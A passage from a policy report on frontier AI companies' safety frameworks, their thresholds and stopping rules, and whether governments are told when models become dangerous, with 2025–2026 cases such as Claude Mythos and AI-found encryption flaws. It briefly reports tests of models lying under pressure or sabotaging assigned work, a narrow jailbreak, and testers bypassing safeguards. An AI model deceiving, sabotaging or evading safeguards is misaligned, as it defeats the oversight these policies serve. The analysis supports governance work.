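Governments left Paris without agreeing on what should happen when a model crosses a threshold, so each company decides for itself. Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a safety framework when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025. In the passages METR collected on accountability, three of the twelve mentioned contacting public authorities about a dangerous model, and only Anthropic made a firm promise, which was to notify the US government. Anthropic dropped that promise from its policy in February 2026.

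### Thresholds and rules for stopping

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Seoul's commitment IV covers both development and deployment, but only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had conditions for halting both. These six also had thresholds. By METR's count, Amazon, xAI and Magic had thresholds too, but Amazon and xAI lacked conditions for halting development, and Magic lacked conditions for halting deployment. Cohere, whose framework focuses on risks to its business customers, had none of the three.

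The conditions also differ in strength. Microsoft wrote that it would pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently mitigate. NVIDIA referred only to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary". OpenAI leaves the final decision on a release to its chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, who may accept whatever risk remains.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 went further than the Seoul commitments. Anthropic promised that if it could not protect a model adequately, even with temporary measures, it would withdraw the model from sale or, where the danger was theft, delete the weights. It added that it should rarely have to do either.

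### How far apart the biological thresholds lie

Several companies set a threshold for models that help people make biological weapons, but they differ on who receives the help, how much help counts and what baseline they compare it with. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, is the only non-American company in this table.

| Company | Who receives the help | What counts as reaching the threshold | Compared with |
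|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (May 2025) | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Significant help in making or obtaining a weapon and using it | Online resources of 2023 |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful" help in creating a known biological threat | Tools available in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | People or groups with low to medium resources | Enough help to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale" | A world without generative AI |
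| G42 | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Enabling that person to develop a biological weapon | No baseline in the definition |

None of the four contains a number. Anthropic defined its threshold in two ways in the same document. In the main text, a model had to help people make or obtain a weapon "and deploy" it, but in the appendix, help with obtaining, producing "or" deploying one was enough. A model that taught novices to grow a pathogen but not to spread it would meet the appendix's definition but arguably not the main text's.

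G42 may never need to run an uplift trial. If its model scores lower on public tests than another company's model that is definitely below the threshold, G42 presumes its own is below too. This saves a small developer a lot of money, but it makes the result depend on how well someone else tested a different model.

The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model crosses a limit. In the earlier example, experts judged 10 percent of the novices' plans workable when the novices had only the internet, and 40 percent when they also had Company A's model. Suppose a third group can use the chatbots that rival companies already sell, and 25 percent of its plans are workable. Company A's model then adds 30 percentage points over the internet alone but only 15 over the rival chatbots. If the limit is 25 points, Company A has a crossing to report only when the baseline is the internet alone.

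Some companies define their thresholds against a baseline that can shift as other models improve. Amazon's threshold requires material uplift beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools". If Amazon counts rival chatbots among those tools, its threshold rises every time a competitor releases a better model. Meta's most serious threshold applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a second model with the same ability might not reach it. OpenAI and Anthropic avoided this problem in 2025 by fixing the baseline at a past year.

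xAI's threshold measures something else entirely. The company would release a model if it answered fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, on a test that xAI had developed with the biosecurity group SecureBio. This is at least a number. But it measures how often the model refuses and not what the model knows, so a model that could turn a novice into an expert would pass if it declined 96 questions in 100. Company A's 30 points, which it measured with the safeguards off, would have no bearing on the result.

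### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues marked each of the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and how it organises its decisions. For each of the 780 marks, they published the passage they relied on, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so a company can dispute a specific mark.

Anthropic got the highest total, 34 percent, and Cohere the lowest, 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would get 54 percent. The gap between the median and the best combination of practices was widest in governance, where they scored 20 and 75 percent. Governance is the easiest area to improve, because companies can borrow practices from older industries. Analysing risk is harder, and the best combination reached only 39 percent.

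All twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining their risk tolerance, the most risk a company is prepared to accept. Most of their thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. Stelling and colleagues want the tolerance in writing because outsiders must otherwise infer it from the safeguards a company chooses, and because a written tolerance lets them see when a company has lowered its standards.

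The oversight scores are more relevant to whether a government would learn that a model had crossed a risk threshold. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could check whether staff had recorded a bad result properly. The median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero.

These scores cover only written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. The benchmark is also demanding. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in a young industry. But companies don't need new science to state how much risk they will accept or who may veto a release. The researchers concluded that the frameworks are more useful to the companies themselves than to outsiders trying to hold them to account.

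### Whom each company said it would tell

The next table shows whom each company planned to tell about a dangerous model or test result, according to the passages METR quoted in December 2025. METR quoted only excerpts, so a company may have promised more elsewhere in its framework.

| Company | Whom it would tell | In what circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A relevant US government entity; the public, in summary | A model needs stronger protection than the company's ordinary standard; at release for the public summary |
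| Google DeepMind | "Appropriate government authorities"; possibly other organisations | A model at a threshold poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety |
| xAI | Relevant law enforcement agencies, if xAI thinks it warranted | xAI learns of an imminent threat of a significantly harmful event |
| OpenAI | An internal safety group and company leaders; the public | Decisions on safeguards and major releases |
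| Microsoft | Executive officers; the public | Decisions on release |
| Amazon | Senior leaders, including the chief security officer and legal counsel; the public | An evaluation exceeds a threshold; at launch for the public |
| Magic | Company leaders and the board | A model exceeds set scores on coding tests |
| Meta | A leadership team | Before release |
| G42 | An internal governance board | Reviews of its most capable models |
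| Naver | The board or its risk committee | An internal working group raises a risk |
| Cohere | Its chief scientist; customers, government agencies and the public, through documentation | Before release; in published documents |
| NVIDIA | The relevant people inside the company | Continuously |

No company named a foreign government in these passages. Anthropic named its home government, and Google DeepMind's wording could include any government with a suitable agency. The other mentions of governments concern different matters. For example, G42 planned to work with government agencies on future standards, and xAI worked with "governmental bodies" to identify which steps towards a weapon its safeguards should block.

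Anthropic's promise was firmer than Seoul's commitment VII because Anthropic wrote that it "will notify" the US government, without adding "as appropriate". The notice was due whenever a model needed stronger protection, including when Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below a threshold. If Anthropic kept such a model for further training or limited use, it also expected to share the details of the evaluation with the US government. The promise had no deadline and did not cover other governments.

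If Company A had adopted this clause, it would have had to contact Washington about its 30-point result even if its safeguards worked perfectly. Under Google DeepMind's clause, A would probably not send a message, because a risk that the safeguards contain is not "unmitigated". If the safeguards failed, A would only "aim" to share information, and only where this would "facilitate the development of safe AI". That is an odd condition for a warning, since a health ministry would want the information to prepare its hospitals, not to develop AI. Under xAI's clause, a laboratory result would not count as an imminent threat, so A would have no reason to contact anyone.

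Google DeepMind's clause is nevertheless the only one of the three that could lead to a warning to the British or Kenyan government. The framework leaves the company's staff free to decide whether the British government, for example, is an appropriate authority.

In a footnote to its framework, Anthropic came close to a commitment to share information across borders. It kept a confidential list of specific weapons-related abilities that would make it strengthen its safeguards, and it planned to share the list with "AI Safety Institutes", in the plural, and with the Frontier Model Forum. The British institute could therefore have received the list, but the list would not have shown whether any Anthropic model had those abilities.

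### Anthropic's revisions in 2026

Companies often revise their safety frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Anthropic's policy had gone through nine versions by July 2026, five of them that year, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

Anthropic's policy changed most in version 3.0, of 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. The policy now separates the mitigations Anthropic will carry out whatever its rivals do from more ambitious ones. Anthropic recommends the more ambitious ones to the whole industry but writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The first group includes a promise to maintain its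 existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, such as programs that screen conversations for weapons work.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could automate AI research, in two situations. If it has a clear lead over its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses that lead. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, it will wait until its own are at least as good. It makes no such promise if several companies are racing and some are careless. In April, Anthropic clarified that it might pause in other circumstances too, and it writes that it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

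Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic (2026) announced the new version as a way to strengthen what had worked and to make its decisions more transparent.

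In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, the company had an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force it into expensive safeguards or even a pause. Critics of a duty to warn have raised the same problem. The argument has some force, since a company that loses less by admitting to a crossing will probably admit to it sooner.

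Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the new version but became more positive after studying it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and a footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent ones. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about this than to leave in place a promise it would not carry out.

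Williams and Freund still objected that a pause would have been a credible signal of serious danger and might have moved governments to act. They argued that a report in which Anthropic calls the risk unacceptably high, then explains why it is releasing the model anyway, will not have the same effect. They also thought Anthropic should press harder for regulation if the real problem is that no company can stop alone. They feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without becoming more open in return.

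The new policy is also hard to reconcile with Seoul's rule for stopping, which makes no exception for companies with careless rivals. Anthropic could reply that the Seoul text lets companies choose the factors that define their thresholds, and that rivals' behaviour can be one of them. But an intolerable risk would then become tolerable once a competitor started taking it.

### What happened to the notice to the US government

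Anthropic's promise to notify the US government is missing from the governance commitments in version 3.0, and it had not returned by version 3.4 of July 2026. Williams and Freund describe the changes in detail but do not mention this one. The closest remaining passage concerns models that could help a well-funded team design a new biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic will identify the most worrying ways this could happen, write recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share these "with policymakers", but it does not specify the country. Foreign officials could therefore receive the recommendations, but these would address a type of threat, and officials would not learn from them that a particular model had crossed a threshold.

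This doesn't mean Anthropic stopped talking to the US government. It now deals with its legal obligations in separate documents, including the compliance framework it published in December 2025 for California's new AI safety law. The framework covers how the company would respond to a safety incident, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025).

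The notice was never meant for foreign governments, so they lost nothing directly. They may have gained from another part of version 3.0, under which Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months discussing whether it believes its models have crossed the relevant thresholds. Officials in Nairobi can read it on the same day as officials in Washington. Anthropic may remove passages for legal reasons or to protect commercial secrets, privacy or public safety, but since July it has had to disclose that it has done so.

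Version 3.0 also included something close to a public warning. Anthropic promised to publish a discussion within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. The rule covered the risks behind Anthropic's thresholds, including biological weapons. By version 3.4, the 30-day rule for internal models covered only risks from automated AI research and from models that might sabotage the work people give them. An internal model that crossed only a biological threshold would no longer trigger it. A thief could still copy such a model's weights, though Anthropic may have reasoned that the model is harmless while only its own staff can use it.

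### The thresholds Anthropic changed

Some revisions changed what counts as crossing a threshold. Version 3.0 dropped nuclear and radiological weapons. It also dropped cyber operations, which Anthropic had been investigating without a formal threshold, and split biological and chemical weapons into known and new types. In May 2026 the company revised the threshold for new types. A model now reaches it if a well-resourced team trying to make a weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists.

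The threshold for automated research changed most often. In 2025 there were two. A model reached the lower one if it could do all the work of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic, and the higher one if it dramatically accelerated AI progress. Anthropic measured progress by "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with improvements in method. It estimated that effective compute grew about 35-fold a year on average between 2018 and early 2024. Two years of progress in a single year would therefore multiply effective compute by 35 × 35, or roughly a thousand.

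Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold. Version 3.4 no longer uses the fixed period or the thousandfold figure. A model now reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches twice its best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

In July Anthropic also decided that one difficult case would not count as crossing the threshold. In this case, progress from human work slows because chips are scarce or the easy ideas have run out, but AI does more and more of the research and keeps the overall pace steady. Anthropic would not count this as a crossing even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI, because the threshold is meant to detect runaway self-improvement and a steady pace is weak evidence of that. The company could therefore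 hand over most of its research to AI without having a crossing to report.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and, in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presented the new version as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets formal thresholds in three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before public release, and one that reaches the "Critical" threshold needs them during development. OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model. In August 2026, the company could not rule out that one of its models had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, according to *Responding to the next frontier of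 critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI's 2025 revision removed persuasion from the tracked risks, saying it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed out that the old Critical threshold had described a model able to talk almost anyone into acting on a belief. Another commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, praised the clearer structure but concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not specified how certain it must be that its safeguards work.

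In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit California's law and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies. The older framework remains the foundation, according to OpenAI (2026). The new document includes risk levels for harmful manipulation, which is close to the persuasion category OpenAI had dropped a year earlier. It also covers external reporting after a critical safety incident, so METR's table entry for OpenAI understates the company's current written policy. However, an incident usually means that something has already gone wrong, so a worrying test score may not qualify.

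Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, which METR compared, the company may continue with a model that has reached a threshold if, for example, the model's security matches that of other models with similar capabilities. This condition becomes easier to meet if competitors protect their models badly. Anthropic describes a similar problem, but Google DeepMind built it into the rule for a single model. The company may also decide that the benefits of publishing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

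Meta's framework had the plainest stopping rule in METR's comparison. Meta would stop developing a model that reached the critical threshold if it could not mitigate the risk, and would not release one that reached the high threshold until it had reduced the risk to moderate. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's reviewers faulted Meta and other companies for retreating from such pledges.

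xAI set a threshold for loss of control, a subject many companies treat only in general terms. It would release a model that was dishonest less than half the time on a test that puts models under pressure to lie. Few people would accept that standard from an accountant. For cyberattacks xAI had no threshold in this version, because outside tests had placed its models below a human professional. It planned to reassess this with later models.

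### Whether the companies explained their changes

Signatories agreed at Seoul to publish any changes to their approach and the reasons for them. In METR's comparison, only Anthropic promised to keep a log of its changes. Microsoft said it would publish updates "where appropriate", a weaker promise than it made at Seoul, and xAI said it intended to publish updates but did not mention giving reasons. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They warned that without a published log, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat.

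Anthropic meets the Seoul rule better than most, because it published a long argument for giving up its unilateral commitment. It did less well on smaller changes. Williams and Freund found no explanation in the new policy for the removal of nuclear and cyber risks, though Bloomberg Government reports that the company's California plan covers both. The log lists version 3.0 only as a comprehensive rewrite and links to a separate summary. In the May entry, Anthropic says it "refines" its approach to updates on individual models. Biological weapons probably dropped out of the 30-day rule then, but a reader would have to compare the two versions line by line to notice.

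OpenAI gave a reason for dropping persuasion from its framework, and the Seoul rule doesn't require critics to find that reason convincing. The rule also doesn't prevent a company from weakening its framework. A signatory that had promised to warn foreign governments could withdraw the promise the next day and still comply with the rule by explaining why.

California has since made part of this rule law. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The state can also fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own framework, according to Stelling and colleagues, although what counts as a violation is still unclear. The fine makes existing promises more credible, but it gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against adding new ones, such as a promise to warn a foreign government.

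## Models that reached thresholds in 2025 and 2026, and which governments were told

Anthropic and OpenAI have shown governments more of their dangerous models than their safety frameworks required. In the best-documented cases of 2025 and 2026, American officials knew something about the models before the public did, and British officials usually did too. The companies do not appear to have published any of their notices to governments, so outsiders can often work out which governments knew early, but rarely when they found out or in how much detail.

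### Two precautionary crossings in 2025

On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stronger protections that its policy called AI Safety Level 3, which it had never used before. It applied them as a precaution, without having concluded that the model had crossed its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for every earlier model but could not do so for Claude Opus 4.

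Anthropic described an uplift trial in the system card for Opus 4, the technical report it published at release. Participants drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, averaged 63 percent. The 38-point gain had wide margins of error, but it would probably have crossed the 25-point limit that Raman and colleagues had proposed. Anthropic instead used the ratio between the scores, about 2.5, which it considered too close to its threshold to dismiss but not conclusive.

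Anthropic added programs that screen conversations in real time for weapons work, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the weights. Its policy at the time also required it to notify a US government body when a model needed this level of protection. It presumably did so, but the date and content of the notice are not public.

According to the system card, American and British government institutes tested Opus 4 before its release, including for weapons-related abilities. This let British officials form their own view of the model before the public knew about it. It is unclear whether Anthropic also told them in advance that it would apply stronger protections. There is no sign that any other government had similar access, so officials in Paris or Seoul probably read the announcement when the public did.

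OpenAI took the same step on 17 July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for users. It treated the product as having reached its "High" threshold in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. A month earlier, OpenAI had announced that it expected its upcoming models to reach this level. Any government could have read that announcement and begun preparing, but OpenAI did not give a release date or any test results.

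Britain again had better information. OpenAI disclosed in September that the British institute had been testing the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May, with access to unreleased prototypes and to versions of its models that don't refuse dangerous requests. The American institute had early access to ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's framework required neither arrangement.

Both companies had a product ready to sell and trusted their safeguards, so they had little to lose by announcing that their models had reached a threshold, unlike a company that has to shelve its model.

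### The first restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, was too dangerous to sell to the public. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders controlled access to the model so that they could fix their systems before attackers had a similar tool (Hersman 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*).

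Anthropic held the model back because of its abilities, much as the companies had promised at Seoul. But the model did not cross a threshold under Anthropic's own policy, because Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from that policy in February. A duty to report threshold crossings would therefore not have applied to the best-known dangerous model of the year.

When Anthropic announced the project, it said it had been discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. The British institute also got access and published an evaluation within about a week. The institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated attack on a company network from start to finish. The evaluation was also useful to other governments, because their cyber agencies could read an assessment by an organization that wasn't selling the model.

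Germany's cyber agency, the BSI, was in contact with Anthropic that spring but appears not to have had the model to test at first. Officials who have a model can check whether it breaks into the kind of system their own ministries use, instead of depending on what the developer chooses to tell them. Governments outside the small group Anthropic was dealing with had to rely on the published material and whatever their allies passed along.

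### The US order of 12 June

Anthropic later released two more advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which is a version of Mythos 5 with more safeguards. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control order that blocked foreign access to both. Anthropic then abruptly disabled them for all users, including Americans, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). Anthropic presumably had no quick way to block only foreign users.

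The government worried that military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern could misuse such models. Anthropic disputed the order. Hersman reports that the company described the trigger as a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards that worked only in some cases. There was no standard process for settling the disagreement. Hersman compares what followed to a "pickup game", in which officials and companies made up the rules as they went, without an agreed set of facts.

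Two weeks later the government partly relented. A Commerce Department letter of 26 June allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "trusted partners", according to CNA's *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'* (2026). *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that the partners were more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. On the same day OpenAI announced that it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. It limited the model to a small group of vetted partners and gave their details to the authorities.

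Anthropic and the government then reached an agreement. According to Hersman, both models returned on 30 June, when the US was due to lift the controls. Users had access again by 1 July.

At Seoul, the companies kept the right to choose the "trusted actors" themselves, but in June 2026 the US government made that choice, and the partners it approved were American. For a few days, US agencies and large US companies could use Mythos 5 to look for weak points in their own systems, while their counterparts in London and Tokyo apparently could not. It is unclear whether the British institute kept any access during the suspension.

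The episode probably did little practical harm to allies, because it lasted less than three weeks. But it shows a weakness in sending warnings through the home government, which can limit what other countries receive even when the company is willing to share more.

The order concerned access to the models, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that it stopped Anthropic from describing the danger to a foreign government. But a foreign agency that wants to run its own tests on the models needs permission from the developer's home government.

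Allied governments were evidently still talking to each other. On 22 June, ten days into the suspension, the Five Eyes intelligence partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned jointly that frontier AI could soon power attacks on well-defended systems. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they wrote, as quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. They named no company. The four partners other than the United States may have seen detailed results from American models, or they may only have agreed with a general American assessment.

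Hersman wants the US government and AI companies to set up regular channels for exchanging information about threats before the next crisis, which she thinks could involve biology. Companies and governments already share some information about cyberattacks, but she writes that no established mechanism existed for biological risks as of July 2026. Without one, US companies and the government would have had to improvise a way to share a biological warning with each other before considering how to send it abroad.

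### The weaknesses in encryption

Later in 2026, researchers at two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, were testing unreleased models when they separately discovered weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed the discoveries in a joint statement on 5 December. The discoveries mattered to every country with an internet connection, because cryptography keeps bank transfers, messages and state secrets private. It does this by relying on mathematical problems that are too hard for an eavesdropper to solve. The weaknesses had always been there, because they lie in the mathematics itself.

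According to the statement, the companies "promptly reported" them to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They do not name any other government they told. They also decided not to publish their methods or the exact dates of the discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

*Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute* (Constantin, 2026) gives a fuller account, based on Axios reporting. Private talks began in the summer with the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, and with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed American safety institute. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told officials that their models were progressing much faster than expected on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The companies had not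 broken it but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The government asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

Anthropic had handled an earlier set of findings differently. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published on 28 July 2026, described two new attacks that Anthropic's researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme. The other worked on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so every government could safely read the details at the same time. The later findings concerned cryptography already in use, which made secrecy much easier to justify.

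The public learned of them on 2 December, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies added that there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to move immediately to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI say the new weaknesses don't affect the official American standards for these methods.

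The NSA did not identify the companies, the algorithms or the nature of the discoveries. It gave practical instructions, such as listing every algorithm a system uses and replacing certain older ones, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). An official in Nairobi could follow the same advice without knowing what prompted it. The announcement described a danger and a remedy while giving attackers very little help, which is close to the bare notice that secrecy supposedly makes impossible.

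### What the allies knew

Britain knew more about the discovery than the public announcement contained. On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed to journalists that the discovery was "new" and "valid". *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the centre had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels. Whitehouse would not identify the affected algorithms, and he referred journalists to the NSA for questions about who had made the discovery and why the details were secret.

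This is the clearest public evidence in any of these cases of a warning being passed from an AI company to its home government and then to an ally. It went through an intelligence partnership decades older than the Seoul commitments. Whitehouse did not say when the Americans told Britain, which could have been in the summer or the day before the announcement.

The News International's *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the NSA's assessment. Germany's BSI similarly called for stronger encryption, according to a Slovak news item published on 3 December, Teraz.sk's *BSI vyzval na posilnenie šifrovania údajov pre obavy z vývoja AI* (2026). The BSI might have had a confidential briefing, or it might equally have read the NSA's announcement and agreed with it, since it had recommended post-quantum cryptography for years.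 It is also unclear how the other Five Eyes members learned of the discovery, though they are likely candidates for a classified warning.

Some private companies probably knew before most of the world's governments. Eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Cloudflare, endorsed the American advice within hours. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had been briefed but could not yet share the details, according to YAC News. It made sense to brief Cloudflare early because it carries a large share of the world's web traffic and can protect millions of sites by changing its own systems, while a foreign ministry can protect mainly its own.

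Governments without the details still have to decide how fast to act, and those who know more have chosen different schedules. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. Britain has kept its existing timetable, under which the highest-priority systems must move by the end of 2030. Both schedules could be sensible, since AI companies are unusually attractive targets. But a government that knows only what the NSA published cannot tell whether to follow the companies or Britain.

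The week also showed why officials are nervous about warnings. On 30 November Anthropic published separate research on a theoretical attack against post-quantum methods, and many people confused it with the secret findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the price of Bitcoin plunged and that even security experts struggled to work out how serious the threat was. The companies and the White House coordinated their statements of 5 December to avoid a repeat.

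The British response suggests that this is not a reason to tell fewer people. Because Whitehouse had been briefed, he could tell journalists that the secret findings were "not in the same ballpark" as Anthropic's research and that the public need not worry about their bank accounts. An official who had learned everything from the news could not have said either with much authority.

Foreign governments were relying on the NSA, an agency whose work includes reading their messages. An intelligence agency that knows of a weakness in foreign encryption may want to use it before anyone repairs it. This problem would not arise with a biological weapon, because no government gains from a neighbour's being unprepared for an epidemic. There is no evidence that the NSA delayed its warning to exploit a weakness, and according to Constantin, it warned the public sooner than even the companies expected.

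The companies disclosed research findings here without declaring that a threshold had been crossed. Anthropic and OpenAI mention neither a safety framework nor a threshold, not even the Critical cyber threshold that OpenAI had been unable to rule out in August. The case is therefore good evidence of how a serious warning is passed on, but weak evidence of how the companies' own thresholds work.

### Britain's access before release

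Britain can also learn about some American models without the US government passing on information, because the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) tests them before release. Little of this testing happened before the Seoul summit. In November 2024 the British and American institutes published joint results on a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they did the same for OpenAI's o1.

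The company gives the testers temporary access to an unreleased model. They test it with their own questions and tasks in areas such as biology and cyberattacks, and give the company their findings before launch. They can also try to bypass the model's safeguards, and they routinely bypassed the ones they tested on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

For a foreign government, such testing is in some ways better than a promise to report threshold crossings. British testers who ran the same trial on the models of Companies A and B would find 30 points for both, so B's silence would not mislead them. They would also notice if a company had set its threshold conveniently high.

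But this access depends on the company's agreement. The company can decide which model to send, how late to send it and what to leave out. It may never send a model it plans to keep for internal use, or one it has shelved because the safeguards failed. Access also depends on the US government, which showed with the June order that it could cut off foreigners from a model a company was willing to provide.

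The encryption case suggests a further limit, which is that a few weeks with a model is enough to measure many of its abilities but probably not to reproduce everything the developer's own researchers discover with it. The weaknesses came to light while the companies were testing unreleased models, yet Britain's cyber agency heard about them from American intelligence. The institute may have known too, but nobody has said so.

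### Which governments hear early

The public evidence supports a rough ranking of governments, with the United States first and Britain a clear second.

| Government | The 2025 precautionary crossings | Claude Mythos in 2026 | The encryption weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Early access through its institute | Discussions about Mythos Preview; control over access to Mythos 5 in June | Direct reports from the companies |
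| Britain | Early testing of Opus 4 and of OpenAI's safeguards | Access to Mythos Preview; position during the June order unclear | Classified warning from its US partner, date unknown |
| Germany | No early notice known | Contact with Anthropic, apparently without the model at first | Public call to act by 3 December; source unclear |
| Most other governments | Public announcements | Public announcements | Public announcement on 2 December |

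The United States was told partly because it is the companies' home government, but that doesn't explain why Britain was told. Britain had an intelligence partnership with the United States and staff who could test models, neither of which came from the Seoul commitments. South Korea co-hosted the summit with Britain and has its own institute, but it does not appear in the public accounts of any of these cases. A government seems to learn of a dangerous model from the news if it has neither close intelligence ties to the United States nor technical staff the companies want to work with.

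This pattern is drawn from four or five episodes at two American companies, and two of those episodes were not threshold crossings under the company's own rules. The episodes are also only those that someone chose to make public. Japan or Canada could have received private notices each time without any public record, in which case the ranking makes other allies look worse informed than they were.

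Many cases may remain unknown. Constantin relays Axios' report that the NSA reviews unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. If so, the US government has learned of dangerous models that never became news, and outsiders cannot tell whether it informed anyone else. Even less is known about China. If a Zhipu AI model crossed a threshold, officials in Beijing could have learned of it within a day or not at all, and no other government would necessarily know.

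## Pledges and laws since Paris, tested for a duty to tell foreign governments

None of the main AI laws and pledges that followed the Paris summit requires a company to warn a foreign government as soon as a model crosses a threshold. The European Union's rules come closest, because an American or Chinese company that sells an advanced model there answers to the AI Office, a regulator within the European Commission. A company that has signed the EU's code of practice must give the Office its test results by the time the model goes on sale.

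| Instrument | Does a crossing trigger a report? | Who receives it | Deadline | Binding? | Does it reach a foreign government? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | No, but the report due at release covers it | EU AI Office | Release in the EU | The Act is; the Code is optional | Yes, if the developer is from outside the EU |
| California's SB 53 | No, but serious incidents do | A state agency | Usually 15 days | Yes | No, for American developers |
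| US executive order, June 2026 | No, but officials ask to see leading models | US government | Up to 30 days before release | No | No known provision |
| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | No | Nobody | None | No | No |
| White House Joint Commitment, September 2026 | None reported | A board committee reviews internal reports | None reported | "Morally" | None reported |
| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | None reported | Nobody, as reported | None reported | Unclear | None reported |
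| OpenAI's memorandum with South Korea, June 2026 | None reported | South Korea's AI safety institute, for technical exchange | None reported | Unclear | Yes, but no known duty to report crossings |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Undecided | "Governments and the public" | "Quick", for incidents | Undecided | Yes, if adopted as proposed |

### What a company must tell the EU's AI Office

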